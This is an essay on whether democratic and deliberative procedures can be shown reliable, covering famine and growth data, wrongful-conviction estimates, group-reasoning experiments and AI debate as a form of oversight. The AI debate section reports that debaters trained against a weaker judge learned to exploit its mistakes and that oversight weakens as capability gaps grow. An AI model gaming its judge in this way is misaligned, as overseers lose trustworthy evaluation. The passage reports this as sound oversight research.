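Estlund's partial answer key is his list of six primary bads: war, famine, economic collapse, political collapse, epidemic and genocide. He used four criteria to choose them. Each must be serious enough that failing to prevent it would outweigh success on many smaller matters. The list must be varied, because a government that avoided six similar disasters might have only one narrow skill. It must also be tractable, meaning short and simple enough for people to draw conclusions from it, and it must meet his requirement of qualified acceptability.

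The last criterion excludes some things that may matter more than anything on the list. If some Christians are right, the damnation of many souls is among the worst things that could happen, but reasonable people reject that belief. Estlund also omits racial apartheid, although he calls it a disaster, because a government's record on genocide may be enough evidence. He does not count every war or collapse, because a war of self-defence may be justified, and the collapse of a political system is a disaster only if keeping the system would not have been worse.

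He supposes that a properly arranged democracy would do far better than random at avoiding the disasters on the list. He takes this to support the view that its decisions in general, weighted by importance, would also be better than random.

The weighting makes this conclusion easier to reach. Suppose every question has two options, and questions about disasters carry 40% of the total weight. A democracy that gets 90% of those right would do better overall than a coin flip even if it got only 24% of the other questions right, since 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.24 is just over 0.5. So a democracy could meet Estlund's threshold while doing much worse than a coin flip on most ordinary legislation.

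Estlund relies on a partial answer key, since he thinks we can independently know a small part of what justice requires. He leaves others to find out whether democracies avoid the disasters on his list.

### Famine, health and growth

The best-known claim about one of these disasters comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who wrote in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no famine has ever taken place in a functioning democracy. He argues that a government facing elections and a free press has a strong reason to prevent famines, and that this is fairly easy to do, for example by offering paid public work to people who can no longer afford food. The Bengal famine of 1943, under British rule, killed millions of people, but India has had nothing comparable since independence. China's famine of 1958–61 killed about 30 million people by Sen's figures, under a government that faced neither an opposition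 nor a free press.

Olivier Rubin, in *The Merits of Democracy in Famine Protection* (2009), argues that famines have occurred in democracies, including Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. A defender of Sen can reply that these were not functioning democracies, or that too few people died to count as a famine. Either reply may be right, but if people decide whether a democracy was functioning by checking whether it had a famine, Sen's claim becomes true by definition and the cases are no longer evidence for it. To test the claim, they need to classify the governments before they look at the deaths.

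Sen himself gave a stronger reason for caution in drawing conclusions from India's success. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and Jean Drèze compared ordinary death rates in India and China, about 12 and 7 per thousand respectively. In India's population of 781 million, the difference meant about 3.9 million extra deaths a year. Every eight years or so, these extra deaths exceeded the total from China's famine. India's democracy had prevented famine for four decades but had done much less about ordinary malnutrition and disease.

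*Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), by Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and James Robinson, compared 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. Countries often become democratic after an economic downturn, which can distort a simple comparison, so the study adjusted for each country's earlier growth. It estimated that becoming a democracy raised income per person by about 20% over 25 years, or roughly 0.7% a year. In the same year, Thomas Bollyky and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that adult life expectancy, excluding deaths from HIV, rose by an average of 3% in the ten years after a country became democratic.

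Michael Ross reached a less favourable result in *Is Democracy Good for the Poor?* (2006). Earlier studies of infant and child mortality had tended to leave out dictatorships that performed well, for lack of data. After he corrected for this and other problems, democracy had little or no effect on child deaths. The earlier researchers had assessed the outcomes correctly, but their sample of countries was unrepresentative.

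All of these studies compare democracies with other governments, so they bear on Estlund's claim that democracy is not much worse than the alternatives. They cannot directly test his claim that it does better than choosing policies at random, since no country has been governed that way.

### Williams's objections

Williams doubts that Estlund's list gives us independent access to correct answers, because people disagree about what belongs on it. Some would count only war, genocide and similar violence, because they think an epidemic is not morally comparable. Others would add suicides and drug overdoses, which can kill as many people as an epidemic. People also disagree about particular events. The 2003 Iraq War was a primary bad if it lacked a justification such as self-defence, but people dispute whether it had one. We may judge an unreliable government reliable if the list is too narrow,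 or make the opposite mistake if it is too broad.

We could give each government two scores, one on a narrow standard and one on a broad one. Williams replies that some citizens would find even the broad standard too lenient and others too strict, so we would need another two scores for that standard, and so on.

This regress matters only if the scores conflict. If democracies did at least as well as other governments on famine, epidemics, overdoses and every other proposed item, they would do at least as well in total, whatever weight a citizen gave each item, and nobody would have to settle the list first. But if democracies prevent famine without reducing child deaths, the result may depend on the weights. This reply also works better for famine than for war, because observers can count deaths from hunger without a theory of justice but need one to judge whether a war was justified.

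Williams's other objection is that even if democracies avoid the disasters, this may not show that they are reliable on other questions. Voters and politicians have a great deal to lose from a war or an economic collapse, so they may take more care over these than over anything else. Similarly, a thermometer with impure mercury might be right at the boiling point of water and wrong at other temperatures.

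Estlund's discussion of famine suggests a reply. Even a large famine usually affects only a small part of a country's population, so purely self-interested voters would have little reason to prevent one. If democracies prevent famines anyway, self-interest can't be the whole explanation, and the concern for others that helps explain their success might improve other decisions too.

But the comparison of India and China supports Williams's conclusion for a different reason. A famine is sudden and makes news, while malnutrition kills gradually and gets less attention. If Sen is right that publicity makes governments act, we should expect democracies to do well with other visible emergencies, such as floods, and less well with slow, scattered harms. A record is a better guide to new cases when we know why the procedure succeeded, because we can then check whether the same causes are present.

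A more modest democrat might give up the second step and support democracy only because it avoids disasters. Williams asks why such a person would not prefer rule by experts if democracy gets everything else wrong. One answer is that experts might be worse at avoiding disasters. A government that wrote excellent tax laws but had a much higher risk of famine would not obviously be the better choice. The modest democrat still needs evidence about how experts would govern to give that answer.

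### Voters and the economy

People agree on some goals that don't involve avoiding a disaster, such as economic growth. Berger and Sales begin *Testing Epistemic Democracy's Claims for Majority Rule* with a theorem about such goals. Two voters may disagree about abortion while both want more people to have health insurance. Suppose each voter is more likely to believe that a candidate is better on insurance when she really is, and that this belief makes him more likely to vote for her. Then being better on insurance raises her chance of winning, provided that voters vote independently and that her being better affects their votes only through their beliefs.

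The voters need not be right more than half the time. A voter who recognises the better candidate 2% of the time, and mistakes the worse one for the better 1% of the time, satisfies the condition. But the conclusion is also weaker than Condorcet's, because the candidate only has a better chance than she would otherwise have had and may still be likely to lose.

To apply this to growth, Berger and Sales used surveys of American voters. For each additional percentage point of growth in average after-tax income, the odds that a respondent voted for the president's party rose by 10% to 32%. When they controlled for whether respondents thought the economy had improved, income growth had almost no separate effect. They infer that growth affects votes by changing what people believe about the economy. They also divided respondents by race, age, education and other characteristics, and found no group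 whose beliefs tended to be the reverse of the truth.

Their estimate that ignorant voters would have changed at least five elections depends on how they define ignorance. They replaced voters' beliefs in each election with the average belief across all years, as if nobody knew anything about the current economy. This reversed the popular vote in 1980, 1992, 2000, 2008 and 2016. When they instead moved beliefs away from the average by a typical amount, the change could have reversed all ten elections since 1980.

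These results are even further from showing that voters choose the better candidate for growth. The model tests whether voters noticed how incomes had changed and judged the president's party accordingly, not how the economy would have done under the other candidate. To judge whether voters were correct to replace Jimmy Carter with Ronald Reagan in 1980, we would need to know what growth would have been in a second Carter term. Berger and Sales point out that one year's growth is a good guide to the next year's, but we can't tell from a growth forecast which candidate would produce more growth.

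The survey answers may also be misleading, because someone who already intends to vote for the president's party may for that reason say that the economy is doing well. Hansford and Gomez (2015), in *Reevaluating the Sociotropic Economic Voting Hypothesis*, argue that models based on surveys taken at a single time therefore cannot test whether beliefs about the economy cause votes. Berger and Sales took account of party loyalty, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

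### Convictions that turn out to be false

A criminal trial is easier to check than an election, because later evidence can show whether the accused committed the crime. But such evidence rarely turns up unless someone looks for it, and lawyers look much harder in some cases than in others.

Justice Antonin Scalia of the US Supreme Court put the error rate of American criminal convictions at 0.027%. *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death* (Gross, O'Brien and colleagues, 2014) explains that this figure comes from dividing the known exonerations by the number of all felony convictions. Nearly all the exonerations were in murder and rape cases, while the convictions included burglary, car theft and tax evasion. The calculation also treats every undiscovered mistake as a correct conviction. About 95% of felony convictions result from plea bargains, and hardly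 anyone re-examines them.

Gross and colleagues studied death sentences because lawyers, courts and governors examine them much more closely than other sentences. Death sentences made up less than 0.1% of American prison sentences but about 12% of the known exonerations between 1989 and early 2012. Of the 7,482 people sentenced to death from 1973 to 2004, 117, or 1.6%, were exonerated in proceedings that began before the end of 2004.

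That percentage is lower than the true rate of false convictions. Some of these prisoners had been on death row for only a year or two, while an exoneration took about ten years on average. Another 36% had left death row, usually for a life sentence, without being exonerated. Once the threat of execution was gone, lawyers and courts gave their cases less attention, and the rate of exoneration fell to about an eighth.

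To correct for this, the researchers used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use when patients leave a study before it ends. Suppose 100 people arrive on death row. In the first ten years, courts exonerate 2 and give 48 others life sentences. In the next ten years, they exonerate 1 of the remaining 50. The simple exoneration rate is 3%, but courts exonerate 2% of the people on death row at the start of each decade. Someone who stays for all twenty years therefore has about a 4% chance of being exonerated (1 − 0.98 × 0.98).

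With the real data, this method gave a 4.1% chance of exoneration for a prisoner who remained under threat of execution for 21.4 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8% to 5.2%. The calculation assumes that prisoners who left death row were as likely to be innocent as those who stayed. This is probably false, because officials are less willing to execute someone they suspect is innocent and more willing to reduce his sentence. When Gross and colleagues assumed that the executed prisoners had no chance of exoneration, and that those with reduced sentences had twice the average chance, the estimate rose to 4.4%. Some exonerated people may also be guilty, but if 10% were, the estimate would fall only to 3.7%. Gross and colleagues consider 4.1% conservative.

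The estimate gives the share of death sentences that were mistaken, and it does not extend to other crimes. Police and prosecutors may pursue a murder case on weaker evidence because somebody has died, so false convictions may be more common in murder cases. The estimate also leaves out guilty people whom juries acquitted, so it is only part of what we would need to judge how reliable capital trials are.

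### The Virginia files

A random audit would find errors regardless of who had a determined lawyer, and Virginia came close to one by accident. In the 1970s and 1980s, before the state's laboratory tested DNA, some of its forensic scientists taped scraps of evidence to their worksheets. According to the Virginia State Crime Commission's *Virginia Post-Conviction DNA Testing Program and Notification Project* (2019), tests of these scraps had cleared three men by 2004. The governor then ordered a review of a random tenth of the files. The laboratory found 31 suitable cases, and testing led to exonerations in three more, or about 10%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 25%.

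The state later tested the rest of the suitable files, whether or not the convicted person claimed to be innocent. Walsh, Hussemann and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the Prevalence of Wrongful Conviction*, examined 430 convictions that involved a sexual assault. DNA testing gave a usable result in 231, and 29 of these results (12.6%) supported a claim of wrongful conviction. After adjusting for differences between cases with and without usable results, they estimated a rate of 11.6%.

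Walsh and colleagues say this may be an upper bound, since a DNA result does not always settle who was guilty. After reading the court records, they moved 14 cases out of the group that supported exoneration. In one, the DNA did not come from the man convicted of rape, but he had confessed to attempted rape, a urologist had said he might have been impotent at the time, and his co-defendant had testified that both men took part. Officials exonerated far fewer people than the estimate might suggest. The Virginia State Crime Commission counts 13 exonerations from a project that tested 969 people's cases, not all of which were sexual assaults.

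DNA can also answer only some of the questions that juries face. It can show that a victim identified the wrong man, as happened to all three men exonerated after the random review, but it usually can't show whether a woman consented or whether a killing was self-defence. *Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions* reports that mistaken identification contributed to about 27% of registered American exonerations, and perjury or false accusation to about 65%. An audit that relied on DNA alone could miss many wrongful convictions involving perjury or false accusation, particularly where the dispute is over what happened and not who was present.

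### Late answers about right and wrong

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can decide which of two rival experts to trust. He suggests, among other things, looking at their track records, which can help even someone who does not understand the experts' reasoning. Some claims that only experts can assess beforehand can later be checked by anyone. Most people can't check an astronomer's calculation of when an eclipse will occur, for example, but anyone in the right place can see whether it happens.

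Sarah McGrath argues in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) that we lack an independent check of this kind on people who claim moral expertise. No later event will show everyone whether a philosopher was right about abortion. We can compare the philosopher's judgements with our own, but then we will count her as an expert only to the extent that she agrees with us. Some moral judgements depend on predictions we can check, such as the prediction that a law will reduce poverty. But even if the law reduces poverty, people may still disagree about whether it was just.

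The closest thing to an eclipse may be a moral question that people once disputed and now consider settled, such as slavery. Slate Star Codex's *The General Factor Of Correctness* (2015) half-jokingly proposes a similar test for economists, which is to trust those who believed that people lived in the Americas before the Clovis culture, back when most people thought the idea absurd. If there is a general ability to sort good ideas from bad ones, these economists have shown it. By the same reasoning, we might trust a method of moral thinking if the people who used it condemned slavery while most of their contemporaries accepted it.

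The test works only with judgements that people made before the question was settled. Nearly everyone now condemns slavery because they grew up learning that it was wrong, so an assembly that condemned it today would show no special ability. A language model trained on modern text would also have learned the answer in advance.

Historical records can be difficult to score. The British House of Commons voted against abolishing the slave trade by 163 to 88 in 1791 and in favour by 283 to 16 in 1807. We could count this as one mistake and one success, or as a single success that came sixteen years late, during which British ships carried hundreds of thousands more people into slavery. Few people in Britain could vote, and the enslaved had no representatives, so we could learn little about a modern assembly from either score.

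We also need to include reforms that turned out to be mistakes. Someone who believed every unpopular theory would have been right about the early settlement of the Americas, and someone who supported every moral reform would have been right about slavery but wrong about eugenics, which many reformers supported in the early twentieth century. Jeremy Bentham's argument, around 1785, that sex between men should not be a crime is impressive, but to judge his method we would have to count his bad recommendations as well as his good ones.

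We know only through moral judgement that slavery was wrong, and moral judgement is what we are testing, so the example won't persuade someone who doubts all moral judgement. It can still help certify a procedure to the public today, although a defender of the slave trade in 1791 would have rejected the answer we now treat as correct.

A procedure that succeeds on settled questions may be less reliable on open ones. Some questions may have become settled because the arguments on one side were unusually strong, or because the people who benefited from the wrong answer lost power. Questions that people still dispute may be harder.

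Suppose that someone nevertheless draws 100 questions at random from a class of settled ones, and that an assembly gets them all right without having learned the answers beforehand. If its failure rate on that class is *f*, the probability of no failures in 100 is

(1 − *f*)^100.

This equals 5% when *f* is about 0.03, so we can be 95% confident that the assembly fails on less than about 3% of such questions. But if only a tenth of the questions it has to decide are of that kind, we know only that it is right about at least 97% of that tenth, and its overall reliability could be anywhere from about 10% to 100%. Testing it on another thousand settled questions would hardly narrow that range.

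## Evidence from experiments in which only the experimenter knows the answer

Settled moral questions make a poor test partly because most people have already learned the answers. An experimenter can avoid this problem by asking questions whose answers she knows and the participants don't. She gives the questions to a small group, or to one person who gets help from an AI system, and counts the correct answers with and without the procedure. This lets her measure directly whether the procedure does better than an alternative. She wants to know how it would perform on questions that nobody can score, so the value of the experiment depends on whether its results carry over to those questions.

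### Puzzles that groups solve better than individuals

In a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people choose A and 4, but nothing on the back of the 4 could break the rule.

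David Moshman and Molly Geil gave Wason's task to 143 students in 1998. Of the students working alone, 10% to 20% solved it, compared with 70% to 80% of those who discussed it in small groups. Estlund's argument about students who study together gives us reason to expect some improvement but doesn't indicate how much. In *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, Mercier, Trouche and colleagues asked people to estimate how well individuals and groups would do on the task. Every sample, including one of psychologists who study reasoning, underestimated the benefit of discussion.

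A group might do well because its members recognise the best argument, or because they follow whoever sounds most confident. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, tried to separate these explanations with a different puzzle. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people say that we can't tell, because we don't know whether Linda is married.

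Among the 87 Swiss students in the main analysis, 22% solved the puzzle alone and 63% solved it after discussing it in groups of three to five. All 11 groups in which somebody already had the right answer adopted it. In four of those groups, the most confident member had been wrong. Three other groups found the answer although none of their members had found it alone.

In a separate online experiment, Trouche and colleagues showed each participant a single written argument against their answer. Of the 166 people who had given the usual wrong answer, 65 switched to the right one. None of the 19 who had solved the puzzle switched to the wrong one. The researchers then changed the question so that "we can't tell" became correct, and showed people the same argument for "yes", which was now invalid. Only one person in 26 was persuaded, so people were responding to the argument's logic and not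 just its wording.

Confidence matters more in some other experiments. When Paul Zarnoth and Janet Sniezek had pairs of people solve easy mathematical problems, the more confident partner was wrong in 12 cases, and the pair adopted the wrong answer in seven of them.

Even the answer to the marriage puzzle was open to dispute. One group had a member with the right answer but did not adopt it, arguing that "married" and "not married" may not cover everyone, since it is unclear where a widower belongs. Trouche and colleagues found this defensible, did not know how to score it, and excluded the group.

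### When the correct answer wins

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin distinguished intellective tasks, which have an answer that one person can demonstrate to others, from judgmental tasks, which do not. Wason's puzzle is intellective, and deciding which of two paintings is more beautiful is judgmental. Many tasks fall in between. In 1986 Laughlin and Alan Ellis set out four conditions for demonstrating an answer. The group must agree on a system of concepts, such as arithmetic, and must have enough information to solve the problem. The members who are wrong must be able to recognise the solution when they see it. The member who is right must have the ability, motivation and time to explain it.

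When all four conditions hold, one correct member is usually enough, a pattern psychologists call "truth wins". On general-knowledge questions, where a member may know the answer without being able to prove it, the correct answer often needs a second supporter. On judgmental tasks, groups tend to follow the majority. The number of correct members a group needs greatly affects its accuracy. Suppose each of five members has an independent 20% chance of finding the right answer. The chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The chance is 26% for at least two and 6% for at least three. The group would do much better than an individual if one correct member could persuade the rest, but much worse if it followed the majority.

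Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, found that the correct answer to a reasoning problem spread through large groups when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show one another their answers.

### Facts that only one member knows

A group can make the wrong choice even when its members together have all the information they need. Suppose four people are choosing between two candidates. Anna has eight good qualities and Bob has four. Everyone knows all of Bob's, but each person knows only two of Anna's, and no two people know any of the same ones. Each therefore starts out preferring Bob, although together they know enough to see that Anna is better. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

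In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus gave groups of four students a similar choice among three candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided the information to create a hidden profile, only 18% did. In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined the results of 65 such studies and found that groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the solution than groups with full information.

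Probability explains part of this. If each member mentions any given fact he knows with probability 0.3, a fact known to all four has a 76% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7⁴), compared with 30% for a fact only one of them knows. The members also have little reason to keep looking once they discover that they all prefer Bob. An observer who saw them take equal turns, listen politely and agree might not realize that they had chosen the worse candidate.

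In 1992 Stasser and Dennis Stewart used a murder mystery in which the clues, taken together, identified the culprit. Groups that believed there was enough evidence to solve the case were more likely to find the culprit than groups that believed they were only judging who was most likely guilty. The result is discouraging for discussions about values, because people who think there is no correct answer to find may stop sharing what they know.

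The correct answer in the experiments with candidates was also unusual, because Anna is the better candidate only if the qualities on the list are good ones and eight of them outweigh four. The experimenters could treat her as the correct choice because they picked qualities that students generally agreed were desirable. They could not have used a candidate's position on abortion in this way.

### Estimates of quantities

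Estimating a number, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, lies between solving a logic puzzle and making a pure judgement, because the question has a correct answer but a person who remembers it can't prove it without looking it up. The average of many independent estimates is often more accurate than most of the individual ones, and some researchers have worried that discussion would spoil this by making people copy one another's mistakes.

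In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) asked an audience of 5,180 people eight questions, which everyone first answered alone. People then formed groups of five. Each group had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of them, and afterwards everyone answered all eight again. The main analysis used the 280 groups with complete data. The average of four groups' answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 members' initial estimates. On the undiscussed questions, answering a second time reduced the error of the average by less than 3%, so the improvement did not come merely from having more time to think.

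Discussion made the estimates within each group more alike, as critics had feared, but it also made the groups differ more from one another. Averaging across groups could therefore cancel some of their errors. Navajas and colleagues found that averaging the revised estimates of five people, each from a different group, was more accurate than averaging everyone's initial estimates. This favours many small discussions over one large one, at least for general-knowledge questions.

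Mercier and Claidière (2021), in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, tested discussion in much larger groups and on several kinds of question. At science fairs in 11 French towns, 1,958 people took part in 33 groups of roughly 20 to 200. They thought about a problem in silence and then discussed it with the people sitting around them, writing down their current answer every minute. The share with the right answer rose from 12% to 84% on the puzzle about who is married, and from 41% to 91% on an arithmetic puzzle. Among the 13 groups given one of these puzzles, the majority was right in 2 before discussion and in all 13 afterwards.

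The results for factual estimates were less impressive. People estimating the number of lifts in the Empire State Building (73) were wrong by 55 on average before discussion and by 48 after it, and the average answer improved in every group. For the number of goals in the 2010 football World Cup (145), people's average error fell from 96 to 52, but the average answer improved in two groups and got worse in the other two. People with extreme estimates had moved towards the middle, which made them more accurate individually but did not improve the average. Discussion therefore did not help with this question if the procedure being tested is to average the answers afterwards.

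Mercier and Claidière also asked how much compensation a worker should receive for losing a little finger, and a diner for eating earthworms in a restaurant meal. They expected discussion to have no systematic effect, because earlier studies with small groups had found none. Mercier and Claidière drew no strong conclusion from the results, because these questions had no agreed answer and were difficult to compare with the others.

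### People and AI systems as assisted judges

AI developers need a way to check answers that they could not have found themselves. Sandwiching is one way to test a method for doing this. A non-expert uses an AI system to answer difficult questions, and experts who already know the answers grade the result. If the method works, the non-expert's answers should move closer to the experts' answers, even when the system is sometimes wrong or misleading.

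The largest recent tests use debate between AI systems. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with a total of 507 people. The questions covered ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken view of the topic.

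In the main comparison, judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, a change that would be unlikely if debate made no difference (*p* = 0.028). In consultancy, where a single AI system argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate helped, but it did not make the judges highly reliable. The percentages fit a group of 92 judges, with 38 right before the debate and 53 right after it. If there were 92, the 95% confidence interval for their final accuracy runs from about 47% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. A weighted vote among several judges did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

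In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate also helped human judges assess factual claims about COVID-19, a topic where people had stronger feelings. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

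AI judges did less well in the experiments of Carro and colleagues. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance (*p* = 0.068). Having several AI judges deliberate or vote did not significantly improve their accuracy. In panels of similar judges, those in the minority abandoned right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. This is the reverse of "truth wins", and it happened even when the judges with the right answer had been more confident. In more diverse panels, the effect was reversed.

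Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps an AI judge. One system proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic said whether it agreed and why. A weaker system then judged whether the solution was correct. The next table compares this with consultancy, which had no critic. The table's macro-F1 score gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

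| Task | Stronger system (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Change in judge's score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
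| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

In the three pairs with large gains, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge. The judge also checked much less once a critic joined in, and summarised the critic's disagreement as testimony. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

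Their condition helps explain the older results. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had AI systems debate questions about a story that the judges could not read. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 60% without it, and AI judges 76% and 48%. That year Zachary Kenton and colleagues found weaker and less consistent benefits when the judge could see all the relevant material. Debaters who have read a hidden story know things the judge doesn't, and they can quote the decisive passage. This solves much the same problem that a hidden profile poses, by giving someone a reason to mention a fact that the others lack.

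A good result may not last as the debaters improve. In 2025 Joshua Engels and colleagues used four games to study how well weaker AI systems could oversee stronger ones. Oversight succeeded most often in debate, but it became less likely to succeed in every game as the gap between the systems grew. Carro and colleagues report that researchers who trained AI debaters with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but that the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. A test of debaters who have not had this training may therefore overstate how reliable the judge will be later.

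### From facts to values

An epistemic democrat might show that a procedure answers factual questions correctly and infer that it probably answers questions about justice correctly too. Williams rejects this inference in a footnote because experts who agree on the facts often disagree about values. So even if all of them are right about the facts, few if any are right about values.

This shows that being right about facts is not enough. Suppose two equally well-informed panels give opposite answers to every one of 50 yes-or-no questions about justice. Exactly one panel is right on each question, so their average accuracy is 50%, however well they did on the facts. Factual reliability can still matter, though. Someone who wants to know whether a prison sentence is just may need to know whether the prisoner committed the crime, and a procedure that gets this right has removed one source of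 injustice.

A defender of the inference can also say that factual and moral questions require some of the same skills. Mercier argues that people are better at evaluating other people's arguments than at producing their own, which is why they reason better when they disagree. Someone who notices that a conclusion doesn't follow in an argument about card puzzles should be able to notice the same flaw in an argument about punishment. Suppose somebody argues that the death penalty is justified because it deters murder and anything that deters murder is justified. One listener may question whether it does deter murder. Another may point out that, on the same principle, the state could threaten to torture murderers' children, which is much like finding a number that refutes a mathematical conjecture.

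I think this reply is right about much of moral argument, but moral counterexamples can be less decisive than mathematical ones. Everyone who can do the arithmetic agrees that the number refutes the conjecture, but people offered a counterexample to a moral principle may accept the unwelcome consequence and keep the principle. In Laughlin's terms, people in such a dispute do not fully share a system of concepts, so the person who is right may be unable to demonstrate it.

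People also apply their reasoning skills less carefully when they find a conclusion believable. In 1983, Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard asked people whether conclusions followed logically from premises. People accepted 71% of invalid arguments when the conclusion was believable, but only 10% when it was not. A divided group may correct this bias because the members who dislike a conclusion will look for the flaw in the argument, but nobody will have a reason to look if the whole group shares a prejudice.

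How much the shared skills help also depends on what kinds of mistakes people make. Suppose an assembly detects 90% of bad arguments that contain a factual or logical error, but only 10% of those whose sole fault is a mistaken value. If 80 out of 100 bad arguments contain a factual or logical error, it will reject 74 of the 100. If only 20 do, it will reject 26. Experiments with puzzles and trivia can measure the 90% rate, but not the 10% rate or how common each kind of bad argument is. When well-informed people have argued about a question for decades, they have probably found many of the factual and logical errors already, so mistaken values may account for a larger share of those that remain.

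People's motives also differ between trivia questions and policy questions. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation*, discussion seems to improve performance when group members disagree but have common incentives. People have no financial interest in whether the Empire State Building has 73 lifts, but a change in inheritance tax makes some of them richer and others poorer.

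In AI debate, it is hard to know whether the critic is better than the judge. Researchers can check this for programming by running the programs, but nobody has an equivalent test for views about justice. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) used subjective questions and so could not measure the judges' accuracy. The effect in its title helps on factual questions if the systems' beliefs are mostly true, but on questions of value it could just move judges towards whatever moral views the systems picked up in training.

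The evidence on whether results carry over between factual questions is mixed. Carro and colleagues tested some judges on a different question from the one debated, within the same topic. For example, a judge might read a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft and then answer a question about an accident in 2000. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They describe this as a benefit that transfers, but the reported *p*-value is 1.0, so the result gives no real evidence of transfer. This experiment concerns what a judge learns from one debate, and a procedure could be reliable on many questions without teaching anyone anything lasting. The French experiment is more relevant to procedures, because the same kind of discussion greatly improved the majority's answers to puzzles but not the average estimate of World Cup goals.

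### Experiments that could test the step

Researchers could test the claim about shared skills without knowing any moral truths. They could write pairs of arguments with the same logical flaw, one about a neutral subject and the other about abortion or immigration, and count how often groups find the flaw in each. They would know the correct answer for both because they put the flaw there. If groups found it in 80% of the neutral arguments but only 40% of the moral ones, results from neutral puzzles would overstate how well the groups reason about values. The researchers could also test whether discussion or an AI critic narrows the gap.

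Experimenters could also use questions whose answers can be proved only later. A group might predict whether a new law will reduce child poverty by a tenth within three years, or whether other scientists will be able to repeat a surprising experiment. Nobody can prove the answer during the discussion, and people may care a great deal about it, so the task resembles a political debate more than a card puzzle does. There is some evidence that discussion helps with such predictions. In forecasting tournaments that Barbara Mellers and colleagues described in 2014, people who worked in teams predicted political events more accurately than people who worked alone.

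To test whether results on puzzles carry over to predictions, researchers could try several procedures on both, such as a simple vote, a discussion followed by a vote, advice from one AI system and a debate between two. Four procedures can be ranked in 24 ways, so if their accuracy rankings on puzzles and predictions were unrelated, the two would match only about 4% of the time. A match would be some evidence that the same procedures do well even when nobody can demonstrate the answer at the time. If the rankings differed, success on puzzles would be little reason to choose a procedure for questions of justice. But Sarah McGrath pointed out that judging whether a law is just differs from predicting what it will do, so even a perfect match would not settle whether the procedures are reliable on questions of justice.

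## Correcting the procedure and its results against each other

Scientists made thermometers reliable without having a trustworthy instrument or a known temperature to start from. In the account that Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, gives in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), they began with fallible beliefs about both instruments and temperatures, and used each set of beliefs to correct the other. Some philosophers think we can test moral judgements, and even elections, in much the same way. If so, the second premise of the argument against certification is mistaken, because we can improve a procedure without independent access to the correct answers.

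### From hands to thermometers

People could tell hot from cold before they had instruments, but not very reliably. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, it will feel cool to the first hand and warm to the second. Early investigators built thermoscopes, which showed changes in temperature through a fluid that expanded or contracted, but had no numerical scale. They had reason to trust a thermoscope because its fluid usually rose when things felt hotter. But the fluid stayed at one level in the lukewarm water, so they could conclude that at least one hand was wrong.

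People thus used thermoscopes to correct the same sensations that had led them to trust thermoscopes. According to *Inventing Temperature*, NYU's lecture slides on the book of the same name, Chang calls the rule behind this step the principle of respect. A new standard should agree with the old one as far as is plausible, but it may overrule the old one in particular cases. People had good reason to overrule sensation here, since the same bowl of water felt warmer to one hand than to the other.

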